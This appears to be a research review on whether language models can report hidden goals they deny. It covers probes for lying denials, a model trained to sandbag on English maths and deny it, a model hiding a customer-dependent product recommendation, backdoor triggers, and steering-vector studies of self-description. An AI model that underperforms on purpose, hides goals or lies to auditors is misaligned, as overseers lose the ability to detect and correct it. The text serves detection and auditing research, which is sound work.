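In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI got better results on some of the same models in *Telling FIBS*. They tested the seven models that Cooney and colleagues had built on Qwen 3.6 and one of their own, which recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to certain customers who ask about renting computer chips. On five of the eight, their probe separated lying denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender models, and only 0.63 on the maths model, whose denials may be sincere.

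The team trained the probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most came from existing datasets to which the team had added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the reply to this question could be true or false, so "yes" was sometimes honest and sometimes a lie. In nearly all the conversations, either the text or common knowledge settled what was true, and none required knowledge of a particular model's secret. To identify false denials of hidden goals, the probes had to detect something that those denials share with more ordinary falsehoods.

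The team's largest probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer with about 7.6 million parameters. It takes activations from six layers and every token of the last question and answer. An ordinary linear probe for the same model, applied at one layer and one token, has about 5,000 parameters.

To score a denial, the team deleted the model's reasoning from the conversation and asked, "Did you respond truthfully?" They filled in "Yes." as the model's reply and recorded the probe's score, then did the same with "No." and took the difference between the two scores. This cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally. Because the reasoning had been deleted, the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a written confession in it.

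*Telling FIBS* also directly compares its axial probe with the older Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared behaviours. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the older one. To see how much the design mattered, the team trained single-layer linear probes on their new data. These had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 in the four deeper layers they tried. The larger design therefore explains about half of the improvement if the comparison is with the best layer, and all of it if the comparison is with the worst.

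The rest could come from several other differences, which the FAR.AI team did not separate. The two studies used different training data, partly different base models, and different honest answers to compare with the lies. For the honest answers, Cooney and colleagues asked about things the model had no secret about, such as the user's age, while the FAR.AI team used truthful denials of the other models' goals. The source of the questions made little difference, as the axial probe scored 0.93 on questions released with the models and 0.95 on questions the team wrote.

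The 0.94 figure also comes from an easier test, in which the reasoning stayed in the conversation. When a model writes that it knows the user is female and then says that it doesn't, the text contradicts itself, much as in the conversations that trained the probe. Without the reasoning, but with the follow-up question, the axial probe's median on the same seven models is 0.90. The probe's size hardly matters in that setting, since the four probe designs, including a set of linear probes applied to a single token, had medians between 0.89 and 0.91 across all eight models. The follow-up question may cause the model to gather the relevant information at that token, where a simple probe can detect it.

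The improvement also looks smaller when the probe is used to classify answers instead of ranking them. At a threshold that flagged no more than 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, which is not far above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The FAR.AI team also set each threshold using honest answers from the model under test, which an auditor could not do without already knowing which answers were honest.

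### Denials and the model's own output scores

The result most directly relevant to reportability comes from a baseline without a probe. After the same denial and follow-up question, Hollinsworth and colleagues computed the self-report logit, counting "No" as an admission, and ranked the denials by it. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report logit | Lies caught, axial probe | Lies caught, self-report logit |
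|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents AI-safety citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Fails at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
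| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The last two columns again use thresholds that flag no more than 2% of honest answers.

A model can have a high AUROC and still answer almost every time that it told the truth, as long as its logit is less negative after a lie than after an honest denial. The published figures don't show how often these models answered "No".

Unlike a probe's score, the self-report logit comes from the scores that determine the next word, so any difference it shows between lies and honest denials has already reached the model's output. This is clearest in the gender models, which deny knowing the user's gender in their visible answers. When they are asked about truthfulness, a difference in their output scores identifies the lies better than the probe does. We would expect this result if the models were concealing information, and it is hard to reconcile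 with their having no access to that information at all.

The probe and the logit can pick up different information despite their similar medians. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the probe caught 42% of lies and the logit caught 7%, so something inside that model distinguishes its lies more clearly than its output scores do. As in the toy model, a weak signal at the output could come from partial suppression or from a weak connection, and nobody has intervened on these models to find out which.

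### What else could raise the score

A model that answered "No" to "Did you respond truthfully?" would admit that something in its reply was untrue, but not what. The probe also learned to detect falsehood, and its score does not identify the objective. Neither the question nor the probe can show an auditor what the model is hiding unless the auditor already knows what to ask about. Both also work only if the model has said something false. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false, for instance by changing the subject. The FAR.AI team excluded such evasive answers.

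The self-report logit might not draw on the objective at all. In the gender models' training data, denials about gender followed reasoning that described the model as denying something it knew. A model could learn from this that its statements about the user's gender tend to be untrue, without using the information that makes it choose "allée" in a translation. To test this, researchers could find the representation behind the feminine endings, remove it while the model answers the follow-up question, and see whether the logit falls to the level of an honest denial. They could also ask the model which of several secrets it had been hiding and compare its scores for the options with those of a model without the secret.

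The lies and the honest denials also differ in subject, which may explain part of the result. The team removed 153 of the 700 questions because they were too general or touched on more than one model's goal, which would have put lies among the supposedly honest answers. But with customers for whom the Bird Labs model has no goal to hide, the probe still tended to rank its denials of the goal it hides from other customers above its other honest denials. The AUROC was 0.75, where no subject effect would give about 0.5.

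Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for topic by comparing the Bird Labs model with one without the goal. Both models denied having the goal, and the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the true denials. This is strong evidence that the probe isn't just responding to the topic. However, the Bird Labs model was the easiest of the eight for the probe, and the two models differ in their weights as well as in whether the denial is true.

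A model that has just reasoned about how to deny something convincingly may also word its denial differently. A stricter test would give several models, including the original Qwen, exactly the same written denial and compare their self-report logits. Any difference would have to come from the weights, and if only the model with the objective had a raised logit, neither the wording nor the subject could explain it.

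The most serious limitation is how the team chose the lies. One AI judge, which knew the hidden goal, picked out answers that specifically denied it. A second judge, which did not know the goal, read the model's reasoning, and the team kept only the answers this judge graded as definite lies. The reasoning for every lie they kept had therefore given the second judge strong grounds to think the model did not believe its own answer. In the printed examples, the reasoning states the hidden behaviour outright. A model produces its reasoning through the same layers and output matrix as its reply, so in cases like these the model had already put the objective into words before anyone measured its logits.

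The high AUROCs therefore come from cases selected for signs of concealment, so they can't be used to estimate how common concealment is among models that deny an objective. They do provide evidence beyond the models' reasoning, because the team deleted that reasoning before computing the scores. The model had to distinguish a false denial from a true one again, using only its weights and the visible conversation. Most of these models, then, could make the distinction without a written confession in view.

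The answers that the filter removed would make a harder test. They include any false denials that a model gave without mentioning its objective in its reasoning, which are more plausibly explained by reflex or inability. If the self-report logit were also raised for those denials, by more than in control models, that would be evidence that information about the objective reaches the output even when the model never writes it down.

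## Denials that may be sincere

A model can pursue an objective in one situation and have no trace of it in its activations when asked about it in another. Its denial would then be false but not a lie. Two of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* may fit this description at least some of the time: the one that fails at maths in English and the one that recommends Bird Labs.

### The model that gets English maths wrong

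Cooney and colleagues built the maths model from instructions that they later deleted. These told Qwen to work through each problem as an expert would, choose the most plausible mistake and include it in the answer, but only when the question was in English. If a user asked about this, Qwen was to reason that it had been trained to underperform and then deny it. If the user asked in Spanish, however, Qwen was to treat them as trustworthy and admit it.

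The resulting disposition is real, since the model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. But the FAR.AI team's axial probe barely separated the model's false denials from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 13 of 282 lies.

The team concludes that the probe is working and that the model does not necessarily believe, in this context, that it has the goal. That conclusion needs independent support, because no result could count against the probe if flagged denials are treated as detected lies and unflagged ones as sincere.

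Some support comes from an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about activations from another run. When the team asked it whether the assistant had responded truthfully, it did worst on the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.85 to 1.00 for the other seven models. At the same strict threshold, it caught 6% of the maths model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the others'. All four probe designs also did worst on the maths model, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64. Its denials therefore look unusually honest under several quite different methods.

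The oracle still beat the axial probe by 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.25, so the probe missed some information, which may have been about the goal or only about the subject of the conversation. The lies all concern maths and the honest answers concern other things, and the oracle uses every layer and every token, whereas the probe uses six layers and the last exchange. A difference in subject could have a large effect here, because the Bird Labs model's denials reached 0.75 even with customers for whom it had no goal to hide.

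The team's other main evidence comes from showing each model an example of its own behaviour. Before asking about the goal, they gave each model a task that brings the behaviour out and left its visible answer in the conversation. For the maths model, this was a maths problem and usually a wrong solution. The probe's AUROC rose on all eight models, including from 0.63 to 0.93 on the maths model. The team thinks the example made the model believe it had the goal, after which the probe detected the false denial.

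However, the example also put a falsehood into the text. Every false denial in this test followed a wrong maths answer, while the honest denials followed tasks from the other models' subjects, such as a question about computer chips, which the maths model has no reason to get wrong. A probe that responded to any earlier falsehood in the conversation would separate the two groups just as well, and the team had trained this probe on conversations containing falsehoods. It would help to follow the wrong maths answer with a question about a goal the model lacks, so that the denial is true. It would also help to run the test conversations through the original Qwen, which does not have the maths model's goal.

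There is also fairly direct evidence that the probe failed. In a separate comparison, the team left the model's reasoning in the conversation and asked no follow-up question. They had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the behaviour. In the printed example, the model writes "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions" and then tells the user that it doesn't underperform. The probe had learned to detect contradictions with earlier text, yet its AUROC was only 0.70, compared with averages of 0.91 and 0.95 for the other two groups of models that Cooney and colleagues built. Missing information can't explain this low score, because the contradiction was in the text. Cooney and colleagues' own, much simpler probe scored about 0.74 on the maths model.

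The FAR.AI team suspects that this model's wording affects the probe. The model tends to write "I am trained to do X", while the others write "I do X" or "I know X". A statement about training doesn't strictly contradict "I don't intentionally underperform", so the probe may have less conflict to detect. Another possibility is that the model is reciting a leftover instruction. The same passage of reasoning contains the line "I need to reason explicitly that I am trained to underperform", which a model could repeat without representing the denial that follows as false. Researchers could test the wording explanation by changing "I am trained to underperform" to "I underperform" in the saved reasoning and rerunning the probe.

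The probe's score of 0.63 comes from a second run, after the team had deleted the model's reasoning from the context. That reasoning was there when the model wrote its denial, and *Telling FIBS* counts reasoning as part of the context when it defines a knowing falsehood. So a low score doesn't show that the original denial was sincere.

In the first run, the question alone was enough to make the model write that it was trained to underperform. The model could therefore report the information in its weights, provided it could reason first. The low scores suggest that it doesn't reliably recall the information without that step. These 282 denials are poor examples of sincerity, and because of the probe's weakness and the way the lies were selected, the study can't show how often the model denies the behaviour without having recalled it. The Spanish exception offers another check. If the trained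 model admits the behaviour in Spanish and the original Qwen doesn't, the trained model can report it under another question without being changed, though the admission could itself be a separate trained response.

### A goal that depends on the customer

The FAR.AI team designed the Bird Labs model to give all customers the same denial, which is false for some and true for the rest. They trained it to imitate a teacher, a copy of Qwen. When the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, the teacher had extra instructions to steer questions about GPUs (the chips used to run AI models) towards renting from Bird Labs, to deny doing so, and to reveal it to anyone who gave a certain password. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the teacher had no extra instructions.

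The student saw only the line giving the customer's tier. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities are. Training on enterprise customers moved the goal into the student's weights, while training on free customers kept the student close to the original Qwen.

| Test on new questions | Enterprise | Free |
|---|---|---|
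| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Denies the goal under repeated questioning | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Reveals the goal when given the password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

At the strict threshold, the axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier denials, about the same percentage as among honest answers.

This is better evidence of dependence on context than the maths experiment, because the tier line contains no information about Bird Labs. A wrong maths answer puts something false in the text for the probe to detect, but the word "enterprise" does not, so the difference must come from what that word triggers in the trained weights. The team selected enterprise denials in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal, and did not apply this filter on the free tier. This probably matters little, because the model stated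 the goal in its reasoning in nearly every enterprise conversation the team checked.

The goal isn't completely inaccessible on the free tier, since the model recited the Bird Labs instructions in the one free-tier reply that responded to the password. The free-tier AUROC of 0.75 might also reflect a faint trace of the goal, or just the subject of the questions. Giving the same questions to the original Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

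*Telling FIBS* describes the free-tier behaviour as a persona, a character the model takes on in a given context, and suggests that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) raises a similar possibility about models that can describe their trained behaviour. It finds that this ability emerges during fine-tuning as a direction tied to a particular domain, and proposes that such models may be adopting context-specific "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified self-awareness.

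If beliefs belong to personas, the enterprise denial is a lie, the free-tier denial is sincere, and there may be no further fact about what the model as a whole believes. The model might still believe on the free tier that it has the hidden goal, without that belief being active, just as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France because the belief will guide them when it becomes relevant. But the belief should become relevant when a prompt asks about the goal directly, and on the free tier the model denied having it 90 times out of 90.

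The questions may have been the wrong ones. "Do you have a hidden goal?" can mean "are you pursuing one now?", and on the free tier the answer is no. It can also mean "would you pursue one with some other customer?", and the answer is yes on either tier, because the weights are the same. A more revealing question for the free tier would be what the model would recommend to an enterprise customer who needed GPUs. If it named Bird Labs and the original Qwen never did, that would show that information about the goal can cross from one context to the other. An auditor needs to know what the model would do with other customers, because every customer uses the same weights. The FAR.AI team warns that probing a model while a harmful persona is inactive may not detect any risk.

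### When the trigger is missing

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* cites earlier work that suggests why a behaviour behind a trigger is hard to report. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter can act much like adding one constant vector to the activations on every input. That vector is still present when someone asks the model about itself, so it can influence the answer. For a behaviour that should appear only after a trigger, training has to make the change depend on the trigger, and the earlier work found that self-knowledge gets worse in such cases.

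The toy model from the start of the report shows how this affects a denial. Suppose the internal quantity g is 2 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and a path adds 2g to the admission logit, with no suppressor. Without the trigger, the admission logit is −3 and the model admits the objective 5% of the time. With the trigger, the logit is −3 + 4 = 1 and the model admits it 73% of the time. A researcher who asked only without the trigger would find nothing to decode and no suppressor to remove. They might wrongly conclude that the model had no path from the objective to its answer, when the path exists but adds nothing because g is 0.

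An objective can therefore be present in a model's weights and active in one context, but absent from its activations when the model is asked about it. The model then denies the objective because it cannot report it, but a change of context can make it able to do so without any change to the model itself.

That cure requires knowing the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) therefore sets a harder standard for models with backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off. It counts a model as self-aware only if the model can name the trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. The paper samples several guesses and scores the one closest to the real trigger. A model without the backdoor may sometimes guess well by luck, so a fair test would also need that model's score.

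A model can also fail to report information that its activations carry. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* studied three models that picked up a broad behaviour from narrow training. One was trained only to answer numbers with the names of former German cities, but it also began expressing German nationalism unprompted. It appeared to carry a signal for "Germanness" even on neutral text, where the other two carried no comparable signal. Yet none of the three described its behaviour correctly until the researchers added an adapter. The paper attributes this to models falling back on stock claims about themselves, such as being helpful and harmless, which long training has made hard to displace.

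### Stock answers and false confessions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of a model's self-description is generic. They asked models to predict their own rates of certain behaviors across nine evaluations, then compared the predictions with the measured rates. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for itself in every subject. The average of the other models' measured rates correlated with Llama's measured rates at 0.37.

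Across all the evaluations, models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The three frontier models in the study were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey method for sensitive topics. The respondent says only how many statements on a list are true, not which ones, and researchers compare the counts with and without the sensitive statement. The method recovered nothing where direct questions had failed, although it was sensitive enough to detect an effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models could have answered correctly but withheld the answer because the topic was sensitive. The study concerns ordinary tendencies,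 and predicting a rate is harder than admitting to a goal. Still, it shows that a model can deny a behaviour because assistants typically deny it, without using any information about itself.

Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many earlier model organisms, also has the opposite problem of confessing to things that aren't true. When Cooney and colleagues asked the original model 22 yes/no questions about objectives and training, it falsely confessed on at least four. It answered yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective". On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, it gave three false confessions, while Google's Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave none.

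One of those 11 questions asked whether the model was trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. Five models that had been trained to do this all answered yes, but so did the original Llama, so their answers aren't good evidence of self-knowledge. One of the five also falsely claimed that it had been trained to attack humanity.

False confessions weaken the evidence that a confession gives an auditor. Suppose a model with some hidden behaviour admits to it half the time. If a model without the behaviour also admits to it 20% of the time, as Llama did for several behaviours, a confession multiplies the odds that the behaviour is real by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the false-confession rate is 2.5%, the highest that Cooney and colleagues found for the newer Qwen models on the same behaviours, a confession multiplies the odds by 20.

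Older claims that a Llama-based model "knows" what it denies therefore need a comparison that many of them lack. The trained model would have to admit to its implanted behaviour more often than the original model does when asked the same questions, and admit no more often than the original to behaviours that neither model has. AuditBench is a set of 56 models, many based on Llama 3.3 70B, with implanted behaviours. Its developers checked only whether each model showed the intended behaviour. None of this proves that these models lack the information, because a tendency to say yes to strange questions can hide real self-knowledge as well as imitate it. Since it is unclear whether the models know what they deny, a lie detector may fail on them because their denials are sincere.

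Moving to a newer base model solves only part of the problem. Qwen's low rate of false confessions is consistent with accurate self-reporting, but a model that denied every unflattering suggestion would make at least as few.

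## Risk-taking models: whether one representation drives both acts and self-descriptions

Some models give more than stock answers when asked about a behaviour they have learned. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on choices that followed a policy, such as preferring risky options. A typical choice was between a large reward with a 50% chance and a smaller certain one. The training examples never described the policy or labelled either option as risky. The models still gave answers such as "I take risky options" when they were later asked about themselves with no examples of their choices in the prompt. Later papers call this behavioural self-awareness.

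This meets the strictest standard of reportability, because the researchers asked the models directly and did not alter them after they had learned the disposition. But nobody had trained these models to hide their preference for risk, so the result shows only that a model can report a learned disposition when nothing interferes.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated the experiment on open models. After training on risky choices, Gemma 2 9B described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of its answers to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A version of Qwen trained to write insecure code reported that it wrote insecure code in 82% of its answers. The paper doesn't report how the models answered the same questions before this training.

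*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A model could pass the risk-taking tests by playing the sort of character who likes risk, but that doesn't explain these reports, because no familiar type of character has a random set of weights.

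### One push along one direction

The minimal-conditions study also asked how small a change to the model could produce these self-descriptions. It used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible low-rank adapter, in a single layer. If the layer originally computes Wx from its input x, the adapted layer computes

Wx + α(a·x)b,

where training sets the vectors a and b, and α is a fixed scale. The input affects how much of b the adapter adds, but the adapter can't add anything that points in another direction. The study then removed even this dependence on the input by replacing the adapter with a single constant steering vector. The table shows how often the models' answers described the trained behaviour. In the word game, the model tries to get the user to say a secret word.

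| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game ("ring") | Word game ("spring") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Constant vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Constant vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-1 figures come from the best layer for each task, which slightly inflates them, but one constant vector still reproduced nearly all of the effect. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost perpendicular, and applying the insecure-code vector made a model describe itself as risk-seeking in only 10–11% of answers. The study therefore describes the ability as domain-specific.

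*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the finding, mentioned earlier in connection with triggers, that an adapter can act like one constant vector. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with a rank-64 adapter, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. They recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 vectors lay along the same line.

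Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain the self-descriptions. The original model already represents concepts such as risk-seeking, and many of its circuits use those representations. Training on risky choices reinforces any change that makes the risky option more likely, and a push along the existing risk-seeking direction is a simple way to do this. The circuits that answer questions about the model use the same representation, so the push also changes how the model describes itself, without any training on self-descriptions.

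When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained on safe choices, the top ten words included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", as well as the unrelated "clarinet". The words about caution support their account, but the self-descriptions could have a simpler explanation. A vector that makes such words more likely will affect a one-word answer to "risk or safety?" whether or not the model is describing itself. This effect can't explain the model's choices, because neither option was labelled as cautious or risky.

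A good control would be to ask the model what someone else prefers, since a general bias towards certain words would change that answer too. Betley and colleagues report that their models could learn different policies for different simulated people and describe each policy correctly, which a general bias can't explain. Neither steering study ran this test on a constant vector.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness*, which is mainly about concept injection, takes the steering-vector result as evidence that models use some form of introspection to describe their tendencies. The vector might instead make the model act like a risk-taker and, separately, answer like one, without the model examining itself. The difference matters little for reportability. In both cases the model would have answered differently without the disposition, so its answer is informative about that disposition.

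### When the push needs a trigger

The earlier point that self-knowledge gets worse when a behaviour depends on a trigger also comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained Gemma to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. The trained model chose correctly on almost 100% of new examples, but it did worse than the original model when asked whether it had such a backdoor.

Even a constant vector could produce this conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which determine what each attention head attends to, so that the heads copy information from the trigger that happens to point towards risk. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's queries, which supports this explanation. If they are right, there is no push towards risk when the trigger is missing, so a self-description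 given without the trigger would have no such push to reflect.

Betley and colleagues did find that models could report triggered policies, so the failure may be specific to Gemma or to this way of training it. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* also found low reporting rates in four fine-tuned versions of a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Each version answered 100 general questions about itself five times, and a question counted as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. The success rate was 0% for two behaviours triggered by cues in the prompt and 17% for switching to French after a trigger string. It was 39% for a model trained to give false answers, which also gave them more often than usual without the system prompt meant to elicit them. This fits the idea that a behaviour is easier to report when it is active during the question, but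 four models are too few to establish it.

### Moving choices and self-descriptions separately

These studies start with a trained disposition and then examine the model's statements. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues measured choices and self-descriptions under the same intervention in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no special training on risk (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*).

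The researchers used two gambling tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is given the number of loss cards among 32 face-down cards, how much each of the other cards pays and how much a loss card costs, and it answers with the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it answers with the number of times it would pump a balloon that pays more with each pump but may burst. For self-descriptions, the researchers used a 44-item personality questionnaire that never mentions risk and a 30-item one about risky activities, such as betting a day's income on horses.

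The team extracted steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by source: instructions to take or avoid risk in the task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of risk-seeking and cautious people, and broad personality profiles. They added each vector to the model's middle layers in one run, subtracted it in another, and measured the difference in the model's answers. They then divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that random vectors produced, and counted an effect as real only if the result exceeded 3.5 in the expected direction. The table gives the medians of these scaled effects.

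| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the last two groups changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and never changed choices. Vectors from the model's own choices changed choices in all 16 tests but typically had no more effect on self-descriptions than random vectors did. Weak steering doesn't explain this pattern, which held when the team made the vectors up to eight times stronger. Putting the descriptions into the prompt as text typically had a much larger effect than the vectors, but it still mainly changed what the models said about themselves.

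The balloon task measurement is less reliable than the others because the models assigned only about 4% of their probability to valid answers, and the team had to rescale that share.

### Why the exception lost most of its effect

Only the task instructions changed both choices and self-descriptions, as a shared representation of risk-taking would. But one of these instructions was "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", followed by more encouragement. The resulting vector could affect choices because it represents either risk or large quantities.

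To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built a vector from the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few". Neither sentence mentions risk, but the vector changed card choices about one and a half times as much as the vector from the risk instruction. They made twelve such vectors for surface features, including large numbers, the vocabulary of the task and the format of a rating scale. They then removed the components along these twelve directions from each steering vector, as ablation does for activations.

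The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, with a 95% interval from 18% to 47%. Weighting the results differently gave 14%. The remaining effect was too small to distinguish from no effect at any strength the team tried. Most of the loss came from the vectors for quantity. Removing the task's vocabulary while holding the number of cards fixed did not reduce the effect. The same procedure left 74% of the own-choice vectors' effect on choices, and about two-thirds of the effect on self-descriptions for each of the three groups that affected them.

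However, taking a risk in this task means turning over many cards. As Kocielnik and colleagues recognise, removing "many cards" may therefore remove part of the risk-taking policy along with the shortcut. The 32% shows that the instructions worked largely through quantity, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of risk that could affect both outcomes. A task in which the risky answer was a small number would better separate quantity from risk.

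The team also combined vectors, adding one that raises risky choices and subtracting one that raises risky self-descriptions. In 77% of such combinations, choices and self-descriptions moved in opposite directions, so a model could be steered to describe itself as cautious while taking more risk. If both depended on one shared direction, the combination would produce a smaller push along that direction, and both would still move together.

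The separation is less complete in later computation. When the team deleted the directions behind the other groups of vectors from the model's activations at every layer, the vectors lost an average of 39% to 68% of their effect, depending on the group. Both questionnaires ask for a number, so the vectors may share a mechanism for producing one rather than a representation of risk. Deleting the twelve surface directions in the same way eliminated the effect on self-descriptions, while deleting twelve random directions left it intact.

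### What the choice vectors represent

The own-choice vectors are the closest match to a goal decoded from behaviour, but they may not represent a disposition. A vector extracted from one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. If it represented a general willingness to take risks, it should have had a substantial effect on both.

The way the team built these vectors suggests why. They ranked card boards by how many cards the model expected to turn over, then subtracted the average activation on the low-ranked boards from the average on the high-ranked ones. But a model might turn over many cards because a board has few loss cards, as even a cautious player would. The vector could represent "this board is favourable" or "the answer is a large number", neither of which would give the model a reason to call itself a risk-taker.

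Betley and colleagues used training to change the model's preference between options, rather than comparing its responses to good and bad odds. Their training data covered many different scenarios, so a shortcut that worked only for cards would not have been enough.

### How both results can be true

A simple linear model shows that the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose adding a vector v raises the score for a risky choice by c·v and the score for a risky self-description by s·v. Let c = (1, 0) and s = (0, 1), so that the two scores depend on separate directions. Then v = (3, 0) raises only the choice score, (0, 3) raises only the self-description score, (3, 3) raises both, and (3, −3) raises the choice score but lowers the self-description score. A single steering vector can therefore change both choices and self-descriptions even if each depends on a separate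 representation.

Training on choices rewards only c·v, so in the linear model it pushes v along c, to (3, 0), and self-descriptions stay the same. They would change only if c and s overlapped. With s = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the same training would raise the self-description score by 1.8. In experiments, self-descriptions did change after training on choices alone, which is evidence of some overlap, at least for the gambles and questions tested.

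Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a connection that was weak in the original model. This may be true of adapters, but it doesn't explain the steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly. Training such a vector leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the route from the vector to the self-description must already have existed. The nine extraction methods may have missed a direction that optimisation can find. There may even be many such directions. When Wang and colleagues retrained vectors for a different task, starting from different random values, the new vectors worked but pointed in quite different directions.

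The studies also used different models, and one-word questions about risk are easier to influence than a long personality questionnaire. A direct comparison would involve training one vector on varied gambles in one of Kocielnik and colleagues' four models, then giving that model both gambling tasks and both questionnaires.

But training doesn't guarantee an accurate self-description. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful material becomes harmful on unrelated topics too. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six such datasets and asked each resulting model which of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, it resembled. The models trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice chose the misaligned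 system in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one, although for 65–97% of the test questions they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts.

The second group's self-descriptions had still changed somewhat. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), these models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) likewise found that such models rate themselves as more harmful after the harmful training than before it, and that the change reverses when further training makes them safe again.

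Weckauff and colleagues also compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless replies with the one that separates misaligned from aligned self-ratings. The two were nearly perpendicular in all six models, including the three that described themselves correctly, so the angle can't explain why the other three didn't. The angle is also only weak evidence about whether behaviour and self-description have a common cause, because the team measured the two directions on different kinds of text and didn't test their effects by steering.

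The insecure-code results show that a model's self-description depends heavily on the question. In the minimal-conditions study, a related Qwen model usually reported that its code was insecure, while Weckauff and colleagues' model always identified with the aligned system. A single model might well do both, reporting a specific habit while denying a general description that covers it.

### A goal found only through behaviour

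Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations, and removing it stops the model from pursuing a hidden goal that the model denies having. If Wang and colleagues' account holds for that goal, the circuits that produce self-descriptions can use the same direction, so the denial needs an explanation other than inability, such as training that suppresses the admission. If the goal is more like the card-task vectors, the direction may have no effect on self-descriptions, and the model may be unable to report the goal. Removing the direction has the same effect on behaviour in both cases, as in the toy model.

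Researchers could tell them apart by strengthening the direction while they ask the model about its goals and measuring the self-report logit. As controls, they would need questions about goals the model doesn't have and random vectors of equal strength. If the logit for the real goal rose more than the logits in both controls, information along that direction could reach the model's answers.

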